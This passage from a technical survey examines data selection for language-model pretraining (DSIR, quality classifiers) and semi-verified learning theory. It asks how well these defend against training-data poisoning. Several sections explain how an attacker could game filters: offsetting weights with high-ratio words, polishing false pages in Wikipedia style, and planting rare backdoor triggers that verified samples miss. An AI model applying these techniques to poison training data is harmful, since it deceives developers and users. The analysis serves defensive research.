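Later studies trained next-word prediction models, usually larger ones, and mostly found smaller gains. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) selected training data from C4, a cleaned web crawl, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference. Neither DSIR nor a fastText classifier beat random selection on average over 15 tests. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model trained on DSIR's selection did better than the one trained on randomly selected data at filling gaps in children's stories (92 against 86 percent) but worse at closing sequences of brackets (1 against 14 percent). Engstrom and colleagues suggest that both methods gave up diversity for cleaner text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) likewise describes DSIR's selections as sometimes covering too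 few kinds of text.

*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that DSIR slightly raised the average score, from 54.3 to 54.7, on Common Crawl pages that had already passed other filters. The best setting kept 95 percent of the pages, so DSIR removed only the worst 5 percent, and at that rate it can't reproduce the reference distribution. Adding arXiv papers and medical text to the reference of Wikipedia and books lowered the average to 54.0, below the score without DSIR, which shows that adding trustworthy text to the reference can make the selection worse.

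In two 2026 papers that introduce rival selection methods, *OPUS* and *Aligning the Query Space* (Dong, Lee and colleagues), DSIR performed slightly better than random selection and slightly worse than the best alternative. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used the text of seven tests as the reference and measured accuracy on those seven tests and four others. DSIR scored lower overall than random selection in three of four settings.

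| Study | Pages selected from | Random or unselected | DSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The Pile | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| *Data, Data Everywhere* | Filtered Common Crawl | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| *OPUS* | FineWeb | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Dong and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline | 57.8 | 56.9 |

The studies used different tests and models, so scores are comparable only within a row. The smaller gains are probably partly because the newer pools had already been heavily filtered, which leaves less for DSIR to remove.

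Kim and colleagues traced much of their poor result to page length. Typical web text is less probable under the reference table than under the web table, so each additional item tends to lower a page's weight, and DSIR therefore favours short pages. It had to pick about 300 million documents from DCLM-Baseline to collect 70 billion tokens, an average of only 230 tokens each. *LESS* (2024), a paper on choosing data for fine-tuning, had also reported a preference for short texts. The original DSIR experiments largely avoided this bias by cutting all text into passages of equal length.

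Kim and colleagues modified DSIR by dividing each page's log weight by its number of items and replacing the random draw with a plain ranking. This version beat random selection in all four settings, though they ran it only once in each. The version that worked best on whole web pages therefore did no resampling and was close to an ordinary cut-off.

### Pages with the same counts get the same weight

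Xie and colleagues acknowledge that n-grams "only capture a superficial word-level overlap". They don't work out what this means for false or planted text, but their formula represents a page only by its counts z₁, z₂ and so on. Two pages with the same counts therefore get the same weight, regardless of what they mean or who wrote them.

Pages that make different claims but have the same DSIR features are easy to write. For example, "the red printer is reliable but the blue printer is faulty" and "the blue printer is reliable but the red printer is faulty" contain the same 11 words and the same 10 pairs of neighbouring words. DSIR gives them the same weight, even with a perfect reference corpus and unlimited data. Importance resampling guarantees that the selection matches the reference corpus in its word and word-pair counts, but these counts don't show which printer works.

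Most edits that reverse a claim change a few word and word-pair counts. Suppose a 500-word page states that a drug increases the risk of stroke, and "increases" is replaced with "decreases". The edit changes one word and the two pairs that contain it, or 3 of the page's 999 items (500 words and 499 pairs). If the ratio f/g is 10 percent higher for each new item than for the item it replaces, the page's weight is multiplied by 1.1³, a 33 percent increase. That adds 0.29 to the log weight, much less than the standard deviation of the random noise that DSIR adds, which is 1.28. A more unusual word could move the weight further, but the direction would depend on how common the word is in each corpus, not on whether the claim is true.

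DSIR doesn't single out a backdoor trigger, even an invented string. It has no category for unknown words, so the hash function puts the string into a bucket with ordinary words and word pairs, and the string gets that bucket's ratio. An attacker who knows the bucket ratios could also offset a suspicious passage by adding high-ratio words elsewhere on the page. Ten extra words or pairs in buckets with a ratio of 2 multiply the page's weight by 1,024.

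Counting longer phrases would separate the two printer sentences, since only one of them contains "red printer is reliable". But the reference corpus probably contains neither version of a four-word phrase about an obscure printer, in which case the tables would not favor the true one. Longer phrases also make the estimates less reliable because each occurs rarely. Kim and colleagues found that a filter based on three-word sequences gave the same accuracy on the target tests as their filter based on single words.

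Replacing n-gram counts with embeddings hasn't improved DSIR so far. Xie and colleagues' version with 384-dimensional embeddings scored 81.4 on GLUE, against 82.3 with hashed n-grams. In a small replication, *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (Gu, Chen and Li, 2025) found that n-grams did better than embeddings on five of six tasks.

Embeddings can also fail to distinguish a claim from its reversal. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example of a widely used model rating a sentence as more similar to its own negation (0.94) than to a paraphrase (0.82). *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) proposes training embedding models to separate a statement from its denial, using contrasting sentences written by a language model. With such embeddings, DSIR could give a claim and its reversal clearly different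 weights, but the true version would get the higher weight only if the reference corpus contained enough text on that subject to favour it.

A feature that recorded whether a page's claims agree with the reference corpus would address the problem more directly, because agreement would be more common in the reference corpus than on the web. But computing it would probably require a large language model, whereas DSIR only counts words.

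## Whether the scores measure style, usefulness or truth

DSIR's word counts cannot show whether a claim is true. Quality classifiers' scores might carry more information, because the classifiers often learn from richer material, such as embeddings or a language model's grades. A high score could mean that a page resembles the reference corpus, that training on it improves test results, that it is well written, or that its claims are correct, and developers call all of these "quality". A filter that measured correctness would stop most belief manipulation, but one that measured resemblance, usefulness or style would stop it only if false pages also happened to score badly.

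### Likeness to the reference corpus

If classifiers select pages that resemble the reference corpus, stricter filtering should make a model better at predicting reference text. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They filtered it with five reference corpora, kept various fractions of the top-scoring pages, and trained a model with 350 million parameters on each selection. They then measured the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its *loss* on the reference corpus, a measure of how badly it predicts that text.

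Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although with a reference of mathematical web pages it fell again at the strictest settings. But loss on the reference corpus fell at first and then rose, for every reference except ARC-Easy itself. The strictest filters based on OpenOrca (machine-written answers to instructions) or KnowledgePile (specialist web documents) produced models that predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web did.

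The density ratio explains this, because it also rewards pages for being rare on the web. Suppose there are four kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Reference corpus | Web pool | Density ratio | After keeping the top 61% | After keeping the top 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose | 50% | 50% | 1 | 82% | 0% |
| Explanations | 40% | 10% | 4 | 16% | 91% |
| Worked exercises | 10% | 1% | 10 | 2% | 9% |
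| Junk | 0% | 39% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The loose filter removes only junk, which brings the selection closer to the reference corpus and lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.79 to 0.29. The strict filter also removes everyday prose because the web has plenty of it. But everyday prose is half of the reference corpus, so removing it makes the divergence infinite. A real model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so its loss rises but stays finite.

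Nait Saada and colleagues checked this explanation by sorting KnowledgePile's own documents into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom one. In effect, the classifier had filtered the reference corpus too, and the group it favoured happened to be the closest to the ARC-Easy test in its embeddings.

Importance resampling should match the reference corpus more closely than a classifier does. The same team tried a version called CRISP, which sorts the web pool into clusters of similar documents and samples the clusters to match the reference. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted OpenOrca text better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but they answered fewer test questions correctly. CRISP gave better test results only when the test itself was the reference.

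In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the web pool, which gave them a much larger "high-quality" corpus. They used that corpus as the reference for a second classifier and kept the top 1 percent of pages. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for a model trained on the larger corpus. They conclude that filtering can beat training on the reference corpus even when that corpus is large enough to train on. However, the larger corpus was itself filtered web text, so the experiment compares strict filtering with loose filtering. It does not show that web pages are better training data than OpenOrca or Wikipedia.

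They also propose a test of quality that does not depend on any benchmark, which they call *data-conditioning*. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if

loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text,

with the same amount of training in both cases. This looks impossible, since the best preparation for predicting dirty text ought to be dirty text. With perfect training it would be. Real training is imperfect, and a model can sometimes learn faster from cleaner examples.

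Shuffled text mostly passed this test. Nait Saada and colleagues made versions of the web data with different shares of the documents scrambled. Models trained on a less scrambled version usually predicted the more scrambled versions better than models trained on those versions did. The exception was models trained on the unscrambled version, presumably because they had never seen scrambled text.

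Tiers of pages sorted by quality score failed the test. Models trained on average-scoring pages did better on the top 5 percent of pages than models trained on that top 5 percent, perhaps because the average pages were more varied. Stricter filtering still raised accuracy, so the scores are not useless. But a high-scoring page is not "cleaner" than an average one in the way that normal text is cleaner than scrambled text. Nait Saada and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject.

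Some of that similarity is accidental. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores until the team also chose short web pages as negative examples. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* instead gave longer text higher scores. Doubling the length of an opinion article raised its score by about 9 points out of 100.

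### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much style alone contributes to a page's score. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. Three classifiers, one from FineWeb-Edu and two from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, then scored both versions of each page for educational value on a scale of 0 to 5.

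| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, graded by Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, graded by Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or less but reached the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting. The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu. Most bad pages therefore stayed out, so an attacker who relied only on this kind of rewriting would usually fail. But the language model rewrote the pages generically, without seeing their scores or making a second attempt at those that failed.

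Rewriting raised some pages' scores by about two points. A chatty review of a chocolate-flavoured tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewriting added a heading and changed "I" to "the user". A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. Neither reached 3, so even a gain of two points may not be enough for a page with so little educational content. A lesson on binary code that already read like teaching material hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

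Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 domains, from science to books and literature, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average in every domain.

Some of the increase may come from changes in content, so the averages measure the effect of style only approximately. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors, and their own examples contain small ones. The tea drinker made the tea "yesterday" and steeped it three times, but in the rewritten version the three steepings happen "over the course of a single day". The rewritten binary-code lesson ends with a new sentence recommending it to educators.

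Better presentation can also be a legitimate reason for a higher score. FineWeb-Edu's developers instructed Llama 3 to award points for coherence and a clear, consistent writing style, so a classifier that scores a tidier page higher is working as intended. The instructions also mention relevance to school subjects, organisation, depth and freedom from advertising, but they don't include correctness. Llama 3 may still give an obvious falsehood a lower score, though a confident, well-organised and wrong explanation satisfies the written criteria.

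Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three master's students grade each of 100 documents using the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The model apparently scored documents too high, and a small classifier trained on such grades would do the same. However, the researchers drew the sample from pages whose scores had changed most with rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

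### Whose writing passes

A filter can favour one style without recognising good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* compares the rebuilt GPT-3 filter with human judgments, including examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students. The correlation between mark and filter score was only 0.12, and the filter score depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products look better than they are scored much higher than the rest, while a question about group travel, which prompted personal stories, produced low scores. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored worse than amateur fan fiction.

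The filter's scores also depend on an article's subject and pronouns, which affects whose text gets through. In the same 2022 work, the researchers scored 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average. Each of these effects was small. A doubling of local house prices raised a school's average by one point, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

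*AboutMe* extends the comparison to ten filters and 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. A classifier using GPT-3's mix of reference corpora scored pages from some occupations much higher than others. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 33 percent of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. These differences reflect the reference corpora, which contain a lot of news and very little about home inspection. In general, pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

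Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour powerful institutions. Nearly all the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, even within the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Scores also did not depend significantly on a country's economic output, although language filters often gave low scores to English pages from Asia, partly because those pages also contained text in other languages.

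In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how filters treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they ran on web text, 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained on Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little informal writing. In the finished datasets, African American Language made up 0.18 percent of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2 but only 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu.

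These figures depend on a program that detects the dialect but makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues used texts that the program gave a probability of at least 0.8 of being in the dialect. When native speakers read texts in that range from another web dataset, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of them. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Some of the filters' apparent bias against the dialect may therefore be reasonable removal of keyword lists.

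This kind of bias matters for security as well as fairness, because it hinders honest writers more than attackers who have studied the filter. Most people whose pages the filter rejects don't know it exists and aren't trying to pass it, so a home inspector writing about basements won't change their style to suit it. An attacker can choose a subject the filter favors, avoid the first person and imitate a newspaper.

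### Usefulness depends on the test and the budget

Benchmark results are the main evidence that high-scoring pages are useful, but some classifiers favour pages that look like benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, tested this by mixing 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranking everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5 percent.

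The classifier's references, OpenHermes and ELI5, also explain this, because their questions and direct answers look like benchmark items. If a page containing a leaked test question is among the top 5 percent that are kept, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon developers found exact copies of 24 percent of MMLU's questions in Olmo 2's training data, which included DCLM's selection, and copies of 1 percent in its predecessor's training data. Models did better on the copied questions, but those questions may also be easier, so the developers could not say how much the leaks had helped.

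Gaperon's own classifier was trained on a language model's grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness. It did not rank test questions unusually high, and the models trained on the pages it selected did rather poorly on benchmarks. The developers attribute the benchmark results mainly to their choice to filter for good language, though they list other possible causes, including details of their training code. Their explanation suggests that a filter for well-written text and a filter for benchmark performance select noticeably different pages. Answer format is also easy to imitate, since a question has the same format whether the answer after it is right or wrong.

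The value of filtering also depends on how much computing power a developer has. Mohri and colleagues compared their unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. The mildest filters made a single check, such as for repeated text on a page, and the strictest was the full DCLM pipeline. They trained models of several sizes on each version, using however many passes over the data gave the best result.

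The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The models were compared by their loss on three collections, two of filtered web text and one of synthetic text, so training on unfiltered data helped the larger models even at predicting the sort of text that filters select. DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, possibly too few for a fair test, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. The unfiltered sample still gave better results.

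The advantage of unfiltered data takes more passes to appear as the pool grows. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered 670-million-token sample needed about one pass to overtake a model trained on the version filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. It needed three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over a sample of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to estimate that the whole DCLM pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest known training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

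This estimate extrapolates the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any Mohri and colleagues tested. It also covers only the RefinedWeb rules, not a quality classifier, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever computing is scarce. But the experiments make it hard to argue that low-scoring pages are harmful in themselves. Developers therefore have a reason to include more of these pages as their computing budgets grow, which could weaken any protection that depends on strict filtering.

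### Correct content

Large models tolerate junk partly because they can distinguish it from normal text. This doesn't help with false statements in normal prose. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size will learn the wrong capital if it is trained on enough repetitions of "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

They searched Common Crawl for such text by choosing four MMLU subjects with rare keywords and asking GPT-5 mini whether the matching documents supported or refuted the correct answers. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the answer and 0.23 refuted it. For world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0. Most of the documents did neither. On these subjects the web is mostly right, which helps to explain why unfiltered data did so well. But the search was small and covered established facts that few people have an interest in lying about.

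Mohri and colleagues also work out when a filter would help with such errors. They assume that a model's probability of giving the right answer equals the share of relevant training text that supports it. Call that share *p*, and let *k* be the filter's retention rate for wrong text divided by its retention rate for right text. After filtering, the probability becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)k).

If *p* is 0.9, the probability rises to 0.95 when the filter keeps wrong text half as often as right text, and falls to 0.82 when it keeps wrong text twice as often. Real models don't simply count documents, but the effect still depends on the ratio of the two retention rates, not on how strict the filter is, as with the poisoned share of a training set.

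The GPT-3 filter apparently keeps true and false text about equally often. In the most direct test so far, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* compares the filter's scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish plenty of true stories, which would hide a small difference between the scores of true and false articles. The filter is also old and only counts words. A classifier trained on a strong language model's grades might do better, particularly if the grading instructions mentioned accuracy, as Gaperon's did.

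Defenders of quality filters can reply that style is still a useful sign of accuracy. People who make the effort to write clear, well-organised prose are more likely to check their facts, and editors correct factual errors as well as spelling. This is plausible for the web as a whole, which includes spam and gossip as well as encyclopedic pages, and it fits the finding that models trained on filtered data do better on tests of knowledge. The news comparison suggests that the connection between style and accuracy is much weaker among professionally written pages.

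The connection between polish and accuracy also depends on who is writing. Suppose a web pool has 1,000 relevant pages, of which 200 are polished and 800 are rough. If 80 percent of the polished pages and 50 percent of the rough ones are accurate, a filter that keeps only polished pages raises accuracy from 56 to 80 percent. If an attacker then adds ten polished pages that are all false, they make up about 1 percent of the pool but nearly 5 percent of the pages that pass the filter.

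Careless writers rarely polish their mistakes, because polishing takes time. An attacker has a reason to do it, and a language model makes it easy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz restyled 100,000 pages with a model that anyone can download.

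## What semi-verified learning asks of a trusted dataset

In theory, a small trusted dataset can do more than favor polished writing. In *semi-verified learning*, a learner has a mostly corrupt dataset and a few data points known to be genuine, and theorists have proved that it can sometimes get close to the right answer. A developer with an enormous unchecked web pool and a small collection of trusted text is in a similar position, so these theorems suggest what a trust anchor could achieve and what properties it would need.

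### One honest cluster and four imitations

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified learning model. A learner receives *n* data points and tries to estimate a property of a distribution *p\**, such as its mean. A fraction α of the points, the *honest fraction*, are independent samples from *p\**, but they are not labeled as such. The remaining points can be arbitrary, and an adversary may even choose them after seeing the honest ones. The learner also receives *k* verified points that are known to come from *p\**, where *k* is much smaller than *n*.

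The honest fraction, α, may be well below one half. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 points on a line, split equally among five normally distributed clusters with centres at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a standard deviation of 1. One cluster is honest and an attacker made the other four, so α is 0.2. The data alone cannot show which cluster is honest, because the points would be the same whichever one it was. A random guess is right one time in five. The average of all the points is 20, which is wrong unless the middle cluster is the honest one.

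One verified point is usually enough to identify the honest cluster. If it lies at 29.3, the honest cluster is almost certainly the one around 30. The learner would choose wrongly only if the verified point fell more than 5 units from the centre of its own cluster, which happens less than once in a million draws. Averaging the chosen cluster's 1,000 untrusted points then gives the centre to within about 0.03, whereas the verified point alone would typically be off by about 1.

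This works because the clusters lie far apart. If neighbouring centres were only 2 units apart, a verified point from one of the middle clusters would fall closer to a wrong centre 32 percent of the time. Averaging nine verified points would reduce that to 0.3 percent. Close imitations are therefore harder to reject, but choosing one by mistake does less damage.

### What the theorems guarantee

Charikar and colleagues built on *list-decodable learning*, an idea from 2008 in which the learner has no verified points and returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. In the example, the list would be the five centres.

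Their main theorem covers problems in which each data point assigns a loss to every possible setting of the learner's parameters. When the learner is estimating a mean, for example, the loss can be the squared distance between the estimate and the point. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and that the parameters lie within a ball of radius *r*. It also needs a limit, *S*, on how widely the slopes of the honest points' losses vary in any direction. The algorithm then finds a small ellipsoid of parameter settings. At least one setting inside it has an average loss on honest data that exceeds the best possible by no more than

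constant × *S* × *r* / √α.

Cutting the honest fraction to a quarter doubles this bound. The corrupt points affect it only through α, wherever the adversary puts them.

To find the ellipsoid, the algorithm gives every data point its own parameters and penalises the size of the ellipsoid that contains them all. A corrupt point can then affect the uncorrupted ones only by stretching the ellipsoid. For each point, the algorithm also looks for an average of other points' parameters that fits the point well, with at least αn/2 points contributing. Uncorrupted points usually pass this test because there are many others like them. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail and starts again.

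The ellipsoid is so small that very little verified data may be enough to choose a setting within it. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single verified point is enough for some losses that depend only on a weighted sum of the point's coordinates.

For estimating a mean, they prove a more specific result. Suppose the honest distribution has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and the dataset has at least *d*/α points, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The algorithm then returns a list of roughly 1/α candidates, and with high probability at least one of them lies within

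constant × σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. If α is 0.2 and the constant is 1, this distance is 3.4σ. That is useless on a line, where a single verified point is typically off by only σ. But some quality classifiers represent documents by 384 numbers, and in 384 dimensions a single verified point typically lies about 19.6σ from the mean. The bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, so the untrusted data helps a great deal there.

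An algorithm for either model can be converted into an algorithm for the other. A learner with a list of *m* candidates needs roughly log *m* verified points to choose a good one, as long as the bad candidates fit verified points noticeably worse. Going from 5 candidates to 25 therefore only doubles the number of verified points needed.

Conversely, a learner without verified points can draw *k* untrusted points at random, treat them as verified, and repeat this many times to produce a list of answers. If a fraction α of the data is honest, each draw is entirely honest with probability of about αᵏ, so the list needs on the order of (1/α)ᵏ answers. With α at 0.2 and *k* at 2, a random pair is honest 4 percent of the time, and 75 pairs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one honest pair.

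### When more trusted data doesn't help

The learner uses verified points to choose a candidate from the list, but the points don't improve the candidates. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in typical semi-verified results depends on α but usually doesn't shrink as the number of clean samples grows.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, overcame this limit for the case when the honest points are normally distributed with a known, equal spread in every direction. By allowing a longer list, they can make the error as small as they like, and the number of verified points needed to choose from the list doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

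However, the method needs a great deal of untrusted data. With α = 0.2, an error of half a standard deviation, and all the unstated constants set to 1, the list has about 32,000 candidates. The guarantee then requires a number of untrusted points that is more than 13,000 digits long. Chen and colleagues note that the requirement grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, but for now the result shows only what is possible in principle.

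The number of verified samples needed also depends on whether the learner knows the spread. Charikar and colleagues consider a learner that knows only an upper limit on it. If that limit is σ in each of 384 dimensions and α is 0.2, the learner needs at least 165 verified samples to get the error below about σ/4 at least half the time, however much untrusted data there is.

In some problems the untrusted data doesn't help. Suppose half of a crowd is honest, and the learner wants to know whether the honest half likes a product. If 60 percent of the honest people and 40 percent of the dishonest ones say yes, the crowd as a whole splits evenly. It also splits evenly if each group does, so even a million unverified answers would not distinguish the two cases.

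*Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (Black and Ye, 2025) uses this kind of construction to study tests of whether a distribution is uniform. It shows that a test may have to rely almost entirely on verified samples, and that the number needed grows with the square root of the number of possible values. A learner that can choose which items an expert checks needs far fewer. With enough unverified samples, it can check mainly values that occur more than once, and the number of checks need not grow with the number of possible values. A reference corpus that developers choose in advance does not offer this advantage.

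### Verified answers from a crowd

Two later versions of the model replace verified samples with verified answers. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider a large set of items, each with a true yes-or-no value. Many reviewers each judge *r* randomly chosen items. A fraction α of the reviewers are reliable and get each answer wrong with a probability of at most *p*, while the others may answer however they like. The learner also receives the true values of a fixed number of random items, which doesn't grow with the size of the set. It can then recover the values of all but a small chosen fraction of the items, provided that

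α > 1/(2 − 2*p*)ʳ.

If each reviewer judges ten items and the reliable ones make no mistakes, slightly more than one reliable reviewer in 1,024 is enough. If the reliable reviewers get 10 percent of their answers wrong, the requirement rises to about one in 357.

Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 possible patterns. Among the reviewers who judged the same ten items, the true pattern must have a share of more than 1/1,024, so the learner can rule out any pattern with a smaller share. Repeating this for every set of ten items leaves a limited number of very different overall answers, and the learner uses the verified values to choose the one closest to the truth. If exactly one reviewer in 1,024 were reliable, the others could make every pattern equally common, and the data would be useless. The method also needs on the order of 10³⁰ reviewers for a thousand items.

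Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, study a learner that pays a crowd to label inputs, for example as spam or not spam. A trusted expert correctly labels a few inputs that the learner chooses. Most workers may be adversarial, and the rest mislabel any given input with probability below α/16. The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is that, with high probability, the learned rule mislabels at most a chosen fraction of inputs. The number of expert labels depends on α and the workers' error rate, but not on that fraction.

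The learner gives each input to several workers. If 80 percent of workers are adversarial and the rest are almost always right, a wrong label can't get much more than 80 percent of the votes. The algorithm accepts a label if about 95 percent of the workers agree, a threshold high enough to allow for chance variation in the votes. Otherwise it asks the expert and removes the workers who were wrong. Adversarial workers therefore have to answer correctly or leave the pool. They can corrupt only the labels, because the learner picks the inputs, whereas an attacker on the web writes the whole document.

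### From data points to web pages

The parts of Charikar and colleagues' model have rough equivalents in pretraining.

| Semi-verified learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|
| Untrusted points | Documents in the web pool |
| Verified points | The reference corpus |
| Honest distribution *p\** | All the text the developer wants |
| Honest fraction α | The share of the pool that is good, or that is not poisoned |
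| Algorithm that reduces the weight of outliers | The quality filter |
| Final estimate | The trained model |

Semi-verified learning assumes that verified points are random samples from *p\**, but a reference corpus is not a random sample of the text the developer wants. DCLM's classifier learned from machine-written answers and forum explanations, while its developers also wanted other kinds of text, such as news, manuals and essays. In the cluster example, suppose the honest cluster is centred at 0 and an imitation at 10, but the supposedly verified points come from around 7. The learner will choose the imitation, and more points from the same source will only strengthen that choice. An attacker who copies the style of a reference corpus benefits from the same kind of error.

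Semi-verified learning algorithms examine the dataset as a whole, whereas a quality filter scores documents one at a time. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm can remove a group of corrupt points because the group pulls the estimate in a direction that the uncorrupted points don't support. A trained classifier gives a page the same score whether it is unique or one of 10,000 that recommend the same printer. The web pool has some effect on scores because it supplies the classifier's negative examples and DSIR's table of web frequencies, but a few hundred poisoned documents would hardly change either. Duplicate removal compares pages but finds only exact or nearly exact copies.

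The crowdsourcing methods rely even more heavily on comparison, because many people answer the same questions. Web pages rarely do. A page can also be only partly corrupt. A post about bicycle brakes might be accurate while a comment below it is poisoned, but under the theory the whole page would have to count as corrupt.

If "honest" means high quality, the honest fraction α is small. DCLM-Baseline kept 1.6 percent of its pool, and an α of 0.016 makes the bound on the mean about 17σ, again with the constant set to 1. In 384 dimensions, that is hardly better than estimating the mean from a single trusted document.

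If "honest" means "not poisoned", α is probably close to 1. With 0.1 percent poison it is 0.999, and the honest majority is so large that the learner can identify it without verified points. Charikar and colleagues cite earlier methods whose error falls towards zero as α approaches 1. For one of them, the error is proportional to √(1 − α), which is about 0.03 here. Attackers have changed how models behave with this little poison, even though it can barely move an average.

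The theorems also don't apply directly to training large neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Even for linear classification, Charikar and colleagues call their general bound essentially vacuous, because a classifier that always gives both answers equal probability would satisfy it.

### Why average error misses a rare trigger

Most of these guarantees limit an average, such as the average loss or the share of wrong labels or items. A model can satisfy them and still fail on every input of a rare kind. For example, Zeng and Shen's learner can meet a target error rate of 1 percent while mislabeling every message that contains a particular string, if those messages make up less than 1 percent of the total.

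Meister and Valiant give an example in which the remaining errors are hard to locate. Suppose the reviews show only that every group of *r* items contains at least one true item. Up to *r* − 1 items could then be false, and they could be anywhere in the set. All the possible answers are almost identical, so the learner's error rate is tiny. But finding the exact answer with any reasonable probability would require verifying a number of items proportional to the size of the set.

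The same reasoning applies to a model with a backdoor. Suppose a clean model and a backdoored one behave identically except on a fraction *e* of inputs from the honest distribution. A verified sample can expose the difference only if it is one of those inputs. Among *k* independent verified samples, the probability that at least one is such an input is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ ≤ *ke*.

DCLM's classifier had about 200,000 positive examples. Suppose that all of them were verified samples and that a trigger occurred in one honest document in a billion. The probability that any of them contained the trigger would be at most 200,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. It would take about 690 million verified documents to have an even chance of including the trigger. If the attacker invents a string that no honest writer uses, no number of verified samples would expose it.

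This bound applies to any method that uses only verified samples to choose between the two models. It doesn't rule out other defences, such as searching the untrusted data for the poisoned documents. The bound is also less discouraging for belief manipulation. If one document in 100,000 discussed the printer brand an attacker was promoting, a set of 200,000 verified documents would have an 86 percent chance of including at least one such document. But that document would help only if it contained evidence against the attacker's claim and the filter used that evidence.

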